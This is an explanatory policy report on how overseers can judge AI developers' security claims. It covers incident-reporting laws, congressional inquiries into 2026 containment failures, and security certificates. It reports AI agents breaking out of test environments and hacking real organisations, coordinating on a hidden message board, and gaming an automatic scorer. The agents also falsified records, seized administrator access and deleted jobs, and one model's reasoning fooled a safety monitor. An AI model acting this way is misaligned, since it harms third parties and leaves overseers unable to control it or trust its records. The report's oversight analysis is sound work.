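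### What reporting laws add

When disclosure is voluntary, a company like B can choose what to reveal. Three American states have tried to remove that choice by requiring developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Illinois followed the other two closely, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

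| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

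California and Illinois cut the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law firm Cooley explains that Illinois counts the deadline from when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, so a developer can't wait until its investigation is over to report. Illinois developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary, usually every three months, of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

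All of this depends on what counts as an incident, and the threshold is high. Under California's definition, developers must report unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which all three states define in nearly the same way, as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. California's definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

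Under that definition, a foreign intelligence service could copy a Californian developer's weights and the company would not have to report it as a critical safety incident until somebody got hurt. The eleven months in which Anthropic's contractors worked without biological filters and the containment failures of 2026 probably wouldn't count either. An overseer could learn most from these events. Because the threshold is so high, most developers will report nothing in most years, so an empty return will be almost no evidence that a company is secure.

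The laws also require developers to disclose the incidents they detect, but not to detect more of them. Even if the laws worked perfectly and covered every kind of incident, developer B would disclose all four incidents it detected instead of two, and developer A would still disclose eight. B would still look twice as safe as A, although it has twice as many incidents. A duty to report detected incidents even gives a company a small reason to detect fewer.

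Rules that help other people notice problems would do more. Illinois requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates to whoever raised them and quarterly summaries for directors. California protects whistleblowers too, but New York's law has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California also lets the public report incidents to the state. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, and an auditor who examined a developer's logs could estimate the share of incidents the developer misses.

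California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of the reports it receives, starting in 2027. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may show whether incidents are rising across the industry but not which developer had them. Legislators who want to compare companies will need access to the reports themselves.

### How to read an incident report

Regulators can learn more about a company from a detailed account of one incident than from its annual incident total. METR (2026), which has access to unreleased models for its evaluations, published a good example in August, describing two attacks on its own systems.

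In March, a METR researcher put an application for running AI agents on a personal cloud machine. A flaw in the application silently switched off its login check. An attacker found it, asked one of the agents to reveal the key METR used to pay for AI models, and spent three weeks using credits worth about $600,000. METR explained that nobody had noticed because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, its dashboard left out some of the relevant requests, and the credits were free, so no bill arrived. These details are more embarrassing than the theft, but readers need them to judge whether METR would miss the same thing again.

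The first figure to look for in a breach record is usually how long the organisation took to notice the breach. When contractors got hold of a key to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model, Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to rud.is. But they had already been able to use the model for about two weeks. A company will naturally publicise its response time, which shows that its emergency staff are good, but the detection time is better evidence about its monitoring.

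How an incident came to light also matters. It is a better sign if a company catches an incident through its own monitoring than if an outside researcher reports it, and either is better than discovering it through the damage. Anthropic disclosed that an employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster, and that the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks. The incident was discovered only because one of those agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee's usage or the extra agents, so it can't confirm its belief that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs.

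METR's second incident began with a tip that hackers were targeting it. During the same weeks, METR had accidentally exposed a tool that could have let outsiders read unpublished test results, including some from models that were not public. METR took nearly all its public services offline, then restored the tool a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher eventually found the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. METR found no sign that the attackers had used the flaw. The quick shutdown would have looked like a quick repair in a table of response times, so an overseer should ask when the developer fixed the flaw for good.

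Repeated incidents with the same cause are worse than unrelated ones, because they mean the company fixed the symptom and left the cause. In both METR incidents, staff had put something on the public internet that gave outsiders more access than intended. METR has since started reviewing applications before researchers publish them and has moved its public services to a separate network. Three of Anthropic's 2026 incidents involved outside suppliers: the contractors' unfiltered traffic, the contractors' stolen key, and the misconfigured test environment that a third party ran. If Anthropic's next serious incident also involves a supplier, that should worry a regulator more than one with an entirely new cause.

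Corrections are good evidence of a company's honesty because admitting a mistake can hurt it. METR disclosed that it had put the faulty tool back online, which nobody outside would otherwise have known. It also volunteered that it had shown its post to several of the AI companies it works with before publication and made what it called minor changes to the wording. Anthropic raised an old risk rating after finding the gap in its filters. An overseer can compare a company's first account of an incident with its last and check who prompted the changes.

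## What did Congress learn when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their records?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Members of Congress asked for the records, and the public accounts of both sets of incidents changed considerably over the next two months. The exchange is a fair test of how much overseers without technical expertise can learn by asking developers for information.

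### What the companies admitted

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an intruder had got into its systems and that it suspected an AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack with their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff connected the models to the intrusion on July 20, following a security alert the day before.

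OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. In the most serious, a model got into a real company's database. Another model published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. The third broke into a company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in. All the tests used environments from Irregular, the security firm whose staff co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environments connected to the internet.

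On August 4, UK AISI reported that models from both companies had also interfered with real accounts and services during its own tests, so government testers have containment problems too.

### The questions and the answers

On August 10, Rep. Casar and 28 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, and he and 21 other members wrote to Anthropic. They also called for hearings, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Both letters asked the companies to publish their logs, the detailed records of what the models had done. Anthropic replied by the August 24 deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late.

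On September 2, Casar called both replies insufficient. The table sorts the main questions by what the companies had made public by mid-September, either in their own reports or in their replies, as Casar describes them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | When the attack began, which models took part, what they were after, when staff noticed | When it found the incidents, what prompted the search, how a model tried to get money |
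| Partly answered | How often models had reached the internet without permission (it admits cases in May and June but gives no count); the models' instructions (described but not released) | Whether there were other incidents; the models' instructions and reasoning (one transcript published); when staff must alert management or the government |
| Unanswered, according to Casar | How often models in use inside the company had overstepped their permissions in the past year; whether monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests; what became of stolen passwords and data | How often models in use inside the company had overstepped their permissions in the past year; which internal systems a compromised model could reach; whether anyone had noticed odd network traffic before July 23 |
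| Not released | The logs | The logs, apart from that transcript |

Both companies were fairly open about incidents the public already knew about, but neither would say how often such incidents happen. That number would have helped Congress most, because it is the closest thing to the true incident total that separated developers A and B in the earlier example. Neither company may have counted, but a company that hasn't counted can say so, give the number it has found so far, and explain how much of its records it has searched.

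The letters made it easy for the companies to leave things out. The one to OpenAI has 23 numbered questions and more than 30 lettered parts (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In both letters, lawmakers also asked for a commitment to guardrails that would "guarantee" no repeat. No honest security engineer could promise that, so Congress can learn very little from the companies' silence on this point.

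Asking the companies to publish the logs was probably a mistake too. Records of a hacking spree contain stolen passwords and working attacks, and Anthropic had already said it was withholding transcripts to protect the victims. The companies would have found it harder to refuse a request to let a committee's technical staff read the logs in confidence.

OpenAI told the lawmakers that it was building systems to shut models down automatically. Until those systems are ready, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). After the next incident, an investigator could check whether staff followed this rule by comparing the time of the alert with the time of the pause.

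### Assurances that outsiders could not test

Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar (2026) replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs.

Casar was right. A week later, Anthropic's September 9 assessment showed that the assurance depended on which safeguard the company meant. Anthropic reported testing several of them against the three incidents. Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that stop dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the malicious software, because the monitor accepted the model's conclusion that it was in a simulation. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and an outsider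 would need both the safeguards and the logs to repeat them.

The best question in either letter was how Anthropic knew what its models believed. Anthropic had said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models thought their targets were part of a simulation. In the letter to Anthropic, also published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the lawmakers pointed out that the evidence for this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The lawmakers asked whether the company had tried anything else, such as rerunning the tests with different evidence shown to the model.

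The September assessment described experiments of this kind. Anthropic reran the malicious-software incident from various points and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that, in July, "we should have avoided making such strong claims", and it now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

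The lawmakers don't deserve all the credit for this, because Anthropic had already mentioned some experiments in its August reply. But anyone who had read the company's earlier research and noticed that it undercut the new claim could have asked their question.

### The break-in that the search missed

Casar's September 2 letter also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earliest known break-in had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, rather than the three months Casar had complained about.

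The July search covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic had compiled the list of those runs with an automated search, which missed a set of runs that also had access. It noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate, so preparing for the outside review improved the record before the review began. Anthropic also replied to Casar in August, and a committee could ask whether it knew about the gap when it replied.

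Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging but doesn't rule out others. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so this one could be missing about half of all incidents. Even this estimate is optimistic, because Anthropic designed the search after it knew what the four looked like. A search for web addresses would also miss a model that did something harmful without leaving the company's own network. And Claude reviewed the transcripts, although one Claude model's reasoning had already misled an automated monitor. An outsider could test such a search by hiding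 invented incidents of several kinds in the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders read its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at its offices over three visits and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. Congress learned from it that the attack on Hugging Face was much larger than OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested. Casar's August letter had asked when "the agent" began the test. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had already described the board at a conference in early August.

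The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting a false solution, whereas the lawmakers had understood that the models were looking for the answers to their test. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Protecting the answers would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

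The investigators were able to check how complete OpenAI's records were. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

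Wijk and colleagues took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They needed the models because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, though it had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol made errors they were slow to catch, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have lied without their noticing. A rival company's model would not have taken part in the attack, but OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's system to read its secrets.

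### Records that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the agents had falsified part of the record so that it showed one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out skilful forgeries, which would be harder to spot.

Casar (2026) wrote that the agents did this to avoid detection. That claim goes further than the investigation, which found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Overseers should still worry, because if an agent can falsify a record to fool a scorer, people can't rely on that record either.

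The agents could also have altered old messages before OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators on July 20, because by July 19 they had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, but can't rule it out.

A developer can reduce this problem by sending its logs, as they are written, to a separate store that the models under test can't reach. It could also give an outsider a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The outsider could detect tampering this way without seeing any secrets. A fingerprint wouldn't reveal an entry that was false from the start, as these 96 transcripts show, so investigators also need a record from outside the agent's machine, such as the network traffic.

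### One week out of ten

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and a summary by Greenblatt (2026) give July 7 to 13 as the dates the investigation covered, while the full report and Casar's letter give June 26 to July 13. According to the full report, the dates differ because OpenAI set the longer period, but virtually all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later.

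OpenAI's timeline runs from May 12, when an agent left the first note for other agents, to July 19, so the transcripts cover about one week out of ten. The investigators were not asked to look at May, when an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, or at the days after July 13, when the agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal service that day, and July 13 because it was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates make sense for a study of the attack, but they leave out most of the evidence about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

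OpenAI also excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs from the scope. It agreed these limits with the investigators on July 29, ten days after its staff began looking into the incident. Outsiders can't tell whether what the staff had learned by then influenced the scope. Developers could avoid this suspicion by agreeing the rules before anything goes wrong, for example that any investigation will cover the period from the first unauthorised act to the last.

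OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, but their private report to the company had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Given these terms, an overseer can put a lot of weight on the findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as the 700 attackers, and less on the report's appreciative tone.

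One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted a law to require it after serious incidents. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the realistic alternative that August was probably no outside investigation.

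METR wants more access than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough investigation would let outsiders run every model involved, try to reproduce its behaviour, and search its training data for earlier cases. At OpenAI, outsiders could not run the main model, which the company had locked away after the incident.

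Anthropic has promised METR better terms. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, so it is unclear whether the longer access has led to different conclusions.

### Senator Hawley's inquiry

Neither company seems to have published a reply to Casar's second letters, which set a deadline of September 15. On September 9, Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded documents by October 1. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its own report. The investigators' reassurance about redactions doesn't resolve this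 complaint, because it covers only their report.

Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI the same day. One of his questions was about the restrictions on the investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

The requests were letters, not subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* warns that such letters often produce documents that answer nothing. It also reports that 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence, which is especially important when some of the records are easy to alter. The September coverage described Hawley's demands but came too early to include a response, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the October deadline.

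Whether "reckless" is the right word depends on who knew what when the tests restarted in July. Casar says that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident either didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May or didn't understand what it meant. If that is true, the company failed to pass on a warning rather than ignoring one. The emails and incident reports from late May to July 8 would probably settle the question, and a senator could understand most of them without technical training.

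## Do security certificates tell good developers from bad ones?

Holding a security certificate doesn't set an AI developer apart, because most companies that sell software to large businesses need the same certificates. Many corporate customers ask for one before they sign a contract. A developer that won't release its logs will usually still show its certificates, which are short and come from an outside assessor.

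### What the common certificates cover

The usual security certificate in the United States is SOC 2, which is strictly speaking an accountant's report, written to standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company describes its security measures, known as controls, and an accounting firm examines them. For example, a control might require a manager to review every quarter who can open which files. In a Type I report, the accountants judge whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The company chooses its own controls, and it can limit the report to security or add any of availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing.

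A company certified to ISO 27001 has identified its information security risks, decided what to do about each one, and shown an assessor that staff follow the plan. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between. ISO 42001, published in December 2023, takes the same approach to AI. The assessor looks for AI policies, people responsible for them, and assessments of how the company's AI systems could affect others.

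Common Criteria certificates are for products, such as smartcards and operating systems. The maker writes down which threats the product should resist, a laboratory tests it against that document, and a government body checks the laboratory's work. The levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a product with a higher level isn't necessarily harder to break.

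Anthropic tells customers that it has SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. The table compares them with the four kinds of claim that developers make.

| | Thieves won't get the weights | Safeguards resist jailbreaks | Tests stay contained | The company follows its safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Weak support: sensible controls existed on one day | None | Weak, and only if the test systems are in scope | None |
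| SOC 2 Type II | Some support, if the systems that hold the weights are in scope | None | Some, if the test systems are in scope | None |
| ISO 27001 | Some support, on the same condition | None | Weak, on the same condition | None |
| ISO 42001 | Almost none | None | Almost none | Weak support: the company has a process for managing AI risk |

The jailbreak column is empty because these assessors don't have to enter any prompts into the model. The standards also don't require the filters that Anthropic's contractors worked without.

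Certificates give only limited support even in the theft column. An accountant can usefully check a sample of records to see whether a second employee approved each request for access to the weights. But the accountant doesn't have to try to steal the weights, and the report doesn't specify what kind of attacker the controls should stop.

### When a seal marked the worse websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. The study covered about half a million of the most visited websites and used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose programs visited sites, entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. The programs also installed each download on a separate virtual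 computer and looked for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The seal's likelihood ratio was therefore about 0.45, so seeing it should have made a shopper slightly more suspicious. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves, and it charged the sites it certified. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on the full list in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

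TRUSTe (2006) had disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and the rest all had to change something before they passed. That could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a certifier can improve every site it approves and still end up with a worse-than-average group if bad sites are more likely to apply. TRUSTe could also have objected that its rules didn't limit how much email a site sent, so some sites failed SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) But shoppers took the seal as a general sign of honesty. A legislator who concludes from an ISO 42001 certificate that a model is safe is making the same mistake.

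### Evidence that certificates can help

Edelman also looked at a stricter privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American network of local business associations. Applicants had to join a local branch, have a satisfactory complaints record and go through a detailed review. Only three of the seal's 287 sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy. That is encouraging, but there would still be about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer untrustworthy sites if this group were no better than the rest. The Bureau later closed the seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

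The evidence for Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is more encouraging. The scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic protections, including prompt software updates and defences against malware, and the British government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that gap probably exists because careful organisations are more likely to apply. The protections probably help too, because the scheme requires specific measures that stop common attacks, whereas SOC 2 lets a company write its own list. However, the required measures are aimed at ordinary criminals and would give little protection against a foreign intelligence service trying to steal model weights.

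Nobody can repeat Edelman's comparison on the largest AI developers, because there are too few of them and they hold much the same certificates. An overseer can learn more from a missing certificate. If one large developer can't produce a SOC 2 Type II report when its rivals can, it should have to explain why.

### Payment terminals that failed against a paper clip

Common Criteria should be harder to pass than a privacy seal, since a laboratory examines the product itself. For *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought Britain's two most popular PIN terminals on eBay and tried to break their security. Cards sent their details to the terminal unencrypted, and the terminal sent the PIN to the card unencrypted too. That connection could be tapped with a paper clip and recording equipment that cost a couple of hundred pounds. A thief could then make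 a magnetic-strip copy of the card and use it to withdraw cash abroad.

Visa had approved both terminals. APACS, the British banks' payments association, had also approved one of them as "Common Criteria evaluated". But GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the scheme in Britain, did not know of the device. APACS had relied on a secret report from a laboratory that it refused to name. Under the scheme, "evaluated" meant only that a laboratory had done some work, while "certified" meant that a government body had overseen the work and that the report was public. Few shopkeepers could have known the difference. After seeing the attack, APACS still refused to withdraw its approval.

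Two terminals are too few to estimate how often approved products fail, but Drimer and colleagues chose them because they were popular, rather than looking for the worst ones. The cards were also partly at fault, because the banks had saved money by issuing ones that couldn't encrypt the PIN. A certified part can therefore belong to an insecure system, which matters for AI developers that run their models on other companies' computers or test them in other companies' environments.

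The researchers blamed a system in which the manufacturer picks and pays the laboratory, and so has a reason to pick a lenient one. They proposed that the bodies that license the laboratories pay $10,000 or more to anyone who finds a flaw in an approved product, so that those bodies would lose money when a laboratory was careless.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether changing these incentives makes auditors more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to be qualified and recertified every two years, and could lose their licence for false reports.

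The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

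Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The fraud was easy to see in the figures for particles from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit and the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. Factories reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

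The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate numbers, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Adopting only one might achieve little. If factories still chose their auditors, for example, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with occasional re-checks. The new system also didn't eliminate false reports.

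Security is harder to re-check than smoke emissions, but much of a SOC 2 Type II report can be re-checked. If the accountants wrote that managers reviewed access rights every quarter for a year, someone else can ask for the records of those four reviews. A regulator could have a second firm repeat a random fifth of the tests at every AI developer, without either firm knowing in advance which tests would be chosen.

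### The Delve allegations

In Gujarat the factory paid the auditor directly, but companies seeking SOC 2 reports often go through a software company that collects their evidence and recommends an accounting firm. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned that accountants were signing many reports within days or weeks, and that their independence could be questioned if a software company that referred clients to them had promised favourable results.

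A month later, an anonymous writer who worked for a client of one such platform, Delve, accused it of fraud. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) alleged that the company gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself for accounting firms to sign. The evidence for these claims came from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. The same sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of the 494 reports.

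Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that licensed, independent auditors tested the controls and issued the final reports, that its minutes and policies were templates for customers to edit, and that similar wording is normal because everyone works from the same standards.

Delve's last point explains the shared sentence well, since companies with the same controls will describe them in the same words. It explains the shared test results much less well. According to deepdelver, all 259 Type II reports in the leak stated that the company had lost no customers during the audit period, that no significant staff roles had changed and that there had been no security incidents. All 259 also left out the same word in the sentence about incidents. If each company had just a 5% chance of losing a customer during its audit, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about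 two in a million. Someone almost certainly copied these results from a template.

Whether the auditors did their own tests before signing is still disputed. Delve itself says customers received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested the controls. Deepdelver compared a few drafts with the published versions and found that only the signature had changed. This suggests the auditors may not have done their own tests, but Deepdelver checked only a small fraction of the reports.

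In April, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve dropped some audit firms, halted any automation that touched audits, and offered customers free new audits. Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack, saying that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen its audit-tracking spreadsheet and used it in a smear campaign. If so, the spreadsheet is genuine. How the writer obtained it has no bearing on whether the audit reports are sound.

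Delve also left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the founders had studied. Kaushik's co-founder, Selin Kocalar, called this "parting ways". All this means that a customer's SOC 2 report from Delve's old process is worth little until another auditor has repeated the work. It does not establish that anyone at Delve intended to deceive, or that any particular customer was insecure.

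Buyers might have guessed from the price that something was wrong. Deepdelver's employer says it negotiated Delve's price for SOC 2 down from $15,000 to $6,000, including ISO 27001 and a 200-hour test by hired hackers. Even if the whole fee had gone to the hackers, they would have earned $30 an hour, so, as in Gujarat, the fee was too low to pay for the work.

### How to read a certificate

A badge on a company's website isn't a certificate. Deepdelver's employer could publish a page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work. An overseer should ask for the SOC 2 report itself, which companies usually share only in confidence, or for the ISO certificate and the list of controls that goes with it. An overseer needs no technical training to check the following.

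An ISO certificate states its scope in one sentence, and a SOC 2 report has a longer description of the system it covers. The overseer should ask whether the scope includes the computers that store the model weights and those used for dangerous tests. Many reports exclude suppliers, such as the cloud company whose data centres hold the weights. The company writes the description in a SOC 2 report, and this may not match the auditor's opinion and test results. Deepdelver describes one report in which the company claimed that auditors had covered all five SOC 2 categories, although they had tested only security.

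A SOC 2 Type II report covers a stated span of months, so a report whose period ended last December can't cover a computing cluster that opened in March. A Type I report covers only one day. A company that has had several years to get a Type II report but has only a Type I should explain why.

An auditor's "unqualified" opinion is favorable, while a "qualified" one means the auditor found a significant problem. The section on test results lists the exceptions, which are controls that failed a test. A few minor exceptions, with the company's explanation of what it fixed, are a reassuring sign that the auditor looked for problems. A long report with no exceptions deserves more questions, as does one in which the auditor often wrote that a control could not be tested.

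Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report. SOC2Auditors, a guide for buyers, recommends checking that the firm has an active licence from a state board of accountancy and belongs to a peer review programme, in which other accountants inspect its work. Membership of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) does not mean a firm is licensed. The Journal of Accountancy notes that the AICPA has given peer reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work. An overseer can also ask who introduced the auditor to the company, what the audit cost and how many days it took.

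The bodies that issue ISO certificates should themselves be accredited, for example by UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States. Both publish lists of the organisations they accredit and the standards each one may assess, so an overseer can check whether an ISO 42001 certificate came from a body accredited for that standard. The international Common Criteria scheme publishes a list of certified products, which included no payment terminals in February 2008.

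## What do connected-car recalls teach?

In December 2013, Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to 20 carmakers to ask how they protected their vehicles from hackers. Cars had begun to connect to the internet through their radios and navigation systems, and Markey had no way to test their security. Sixteen companies answered. *Tracking & Hacking*, the report he published in February 2015, found that only two of the 16 could describe a way to detect an intrusion and respond to it as it happened (Claims Journal, 2015).

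A non-expert could ask this question and understand the answer. It is hard for anyone to say whether a car is secure, but a company that has a system for noticing intrusions can describe it in a paragraph. Fourteen companies gave answers that hurt them, which is strong evidence. The two good answers are weaker evidence, because Markey's staff couldn't check them and a company without a working system could have described one anyway.

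Most of the companies also told Markey that they knew of no past hacking or couldn't report on it. Those answers gave little reassurance because the companies couldn't detect intrusions. Markey had asked about both past hacking and the ability to detect it, so even people who knew nothing about cars could see the problem.

A company's failure to answer was harder to interpret. Tesla, for example, didn't answer, although it could already update its cars' software remotely, which few of the other companies could do.

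A questionnaire also records only what a company knows on the day it answers. In January 2014, about a month after Markey's letters went out, an outside tester found a serious flaw in Fiat Chrysler's radios. Fiat Chrysler, which answered Markey's letter, did not tell the car safety regulator about the flaw for another 18 months.

### A Jeep on a highway

On July 21, 2015, Wired published Andy Greenberg's account of driving a Jeep Cherokee on a St. Louis highway while two security researchers, Charlie Miller of Twitter and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive, interfered with it from miles away. Greenberg told PBS News Hour that they turned up the music, started the wipers and then cut the transmission as trucks sped past. Later they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. Two days after the article came out, Fiat Chrysler filed a recall of 1.4 million vehicles, the first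 recall prompted by cybersecurity concerns.

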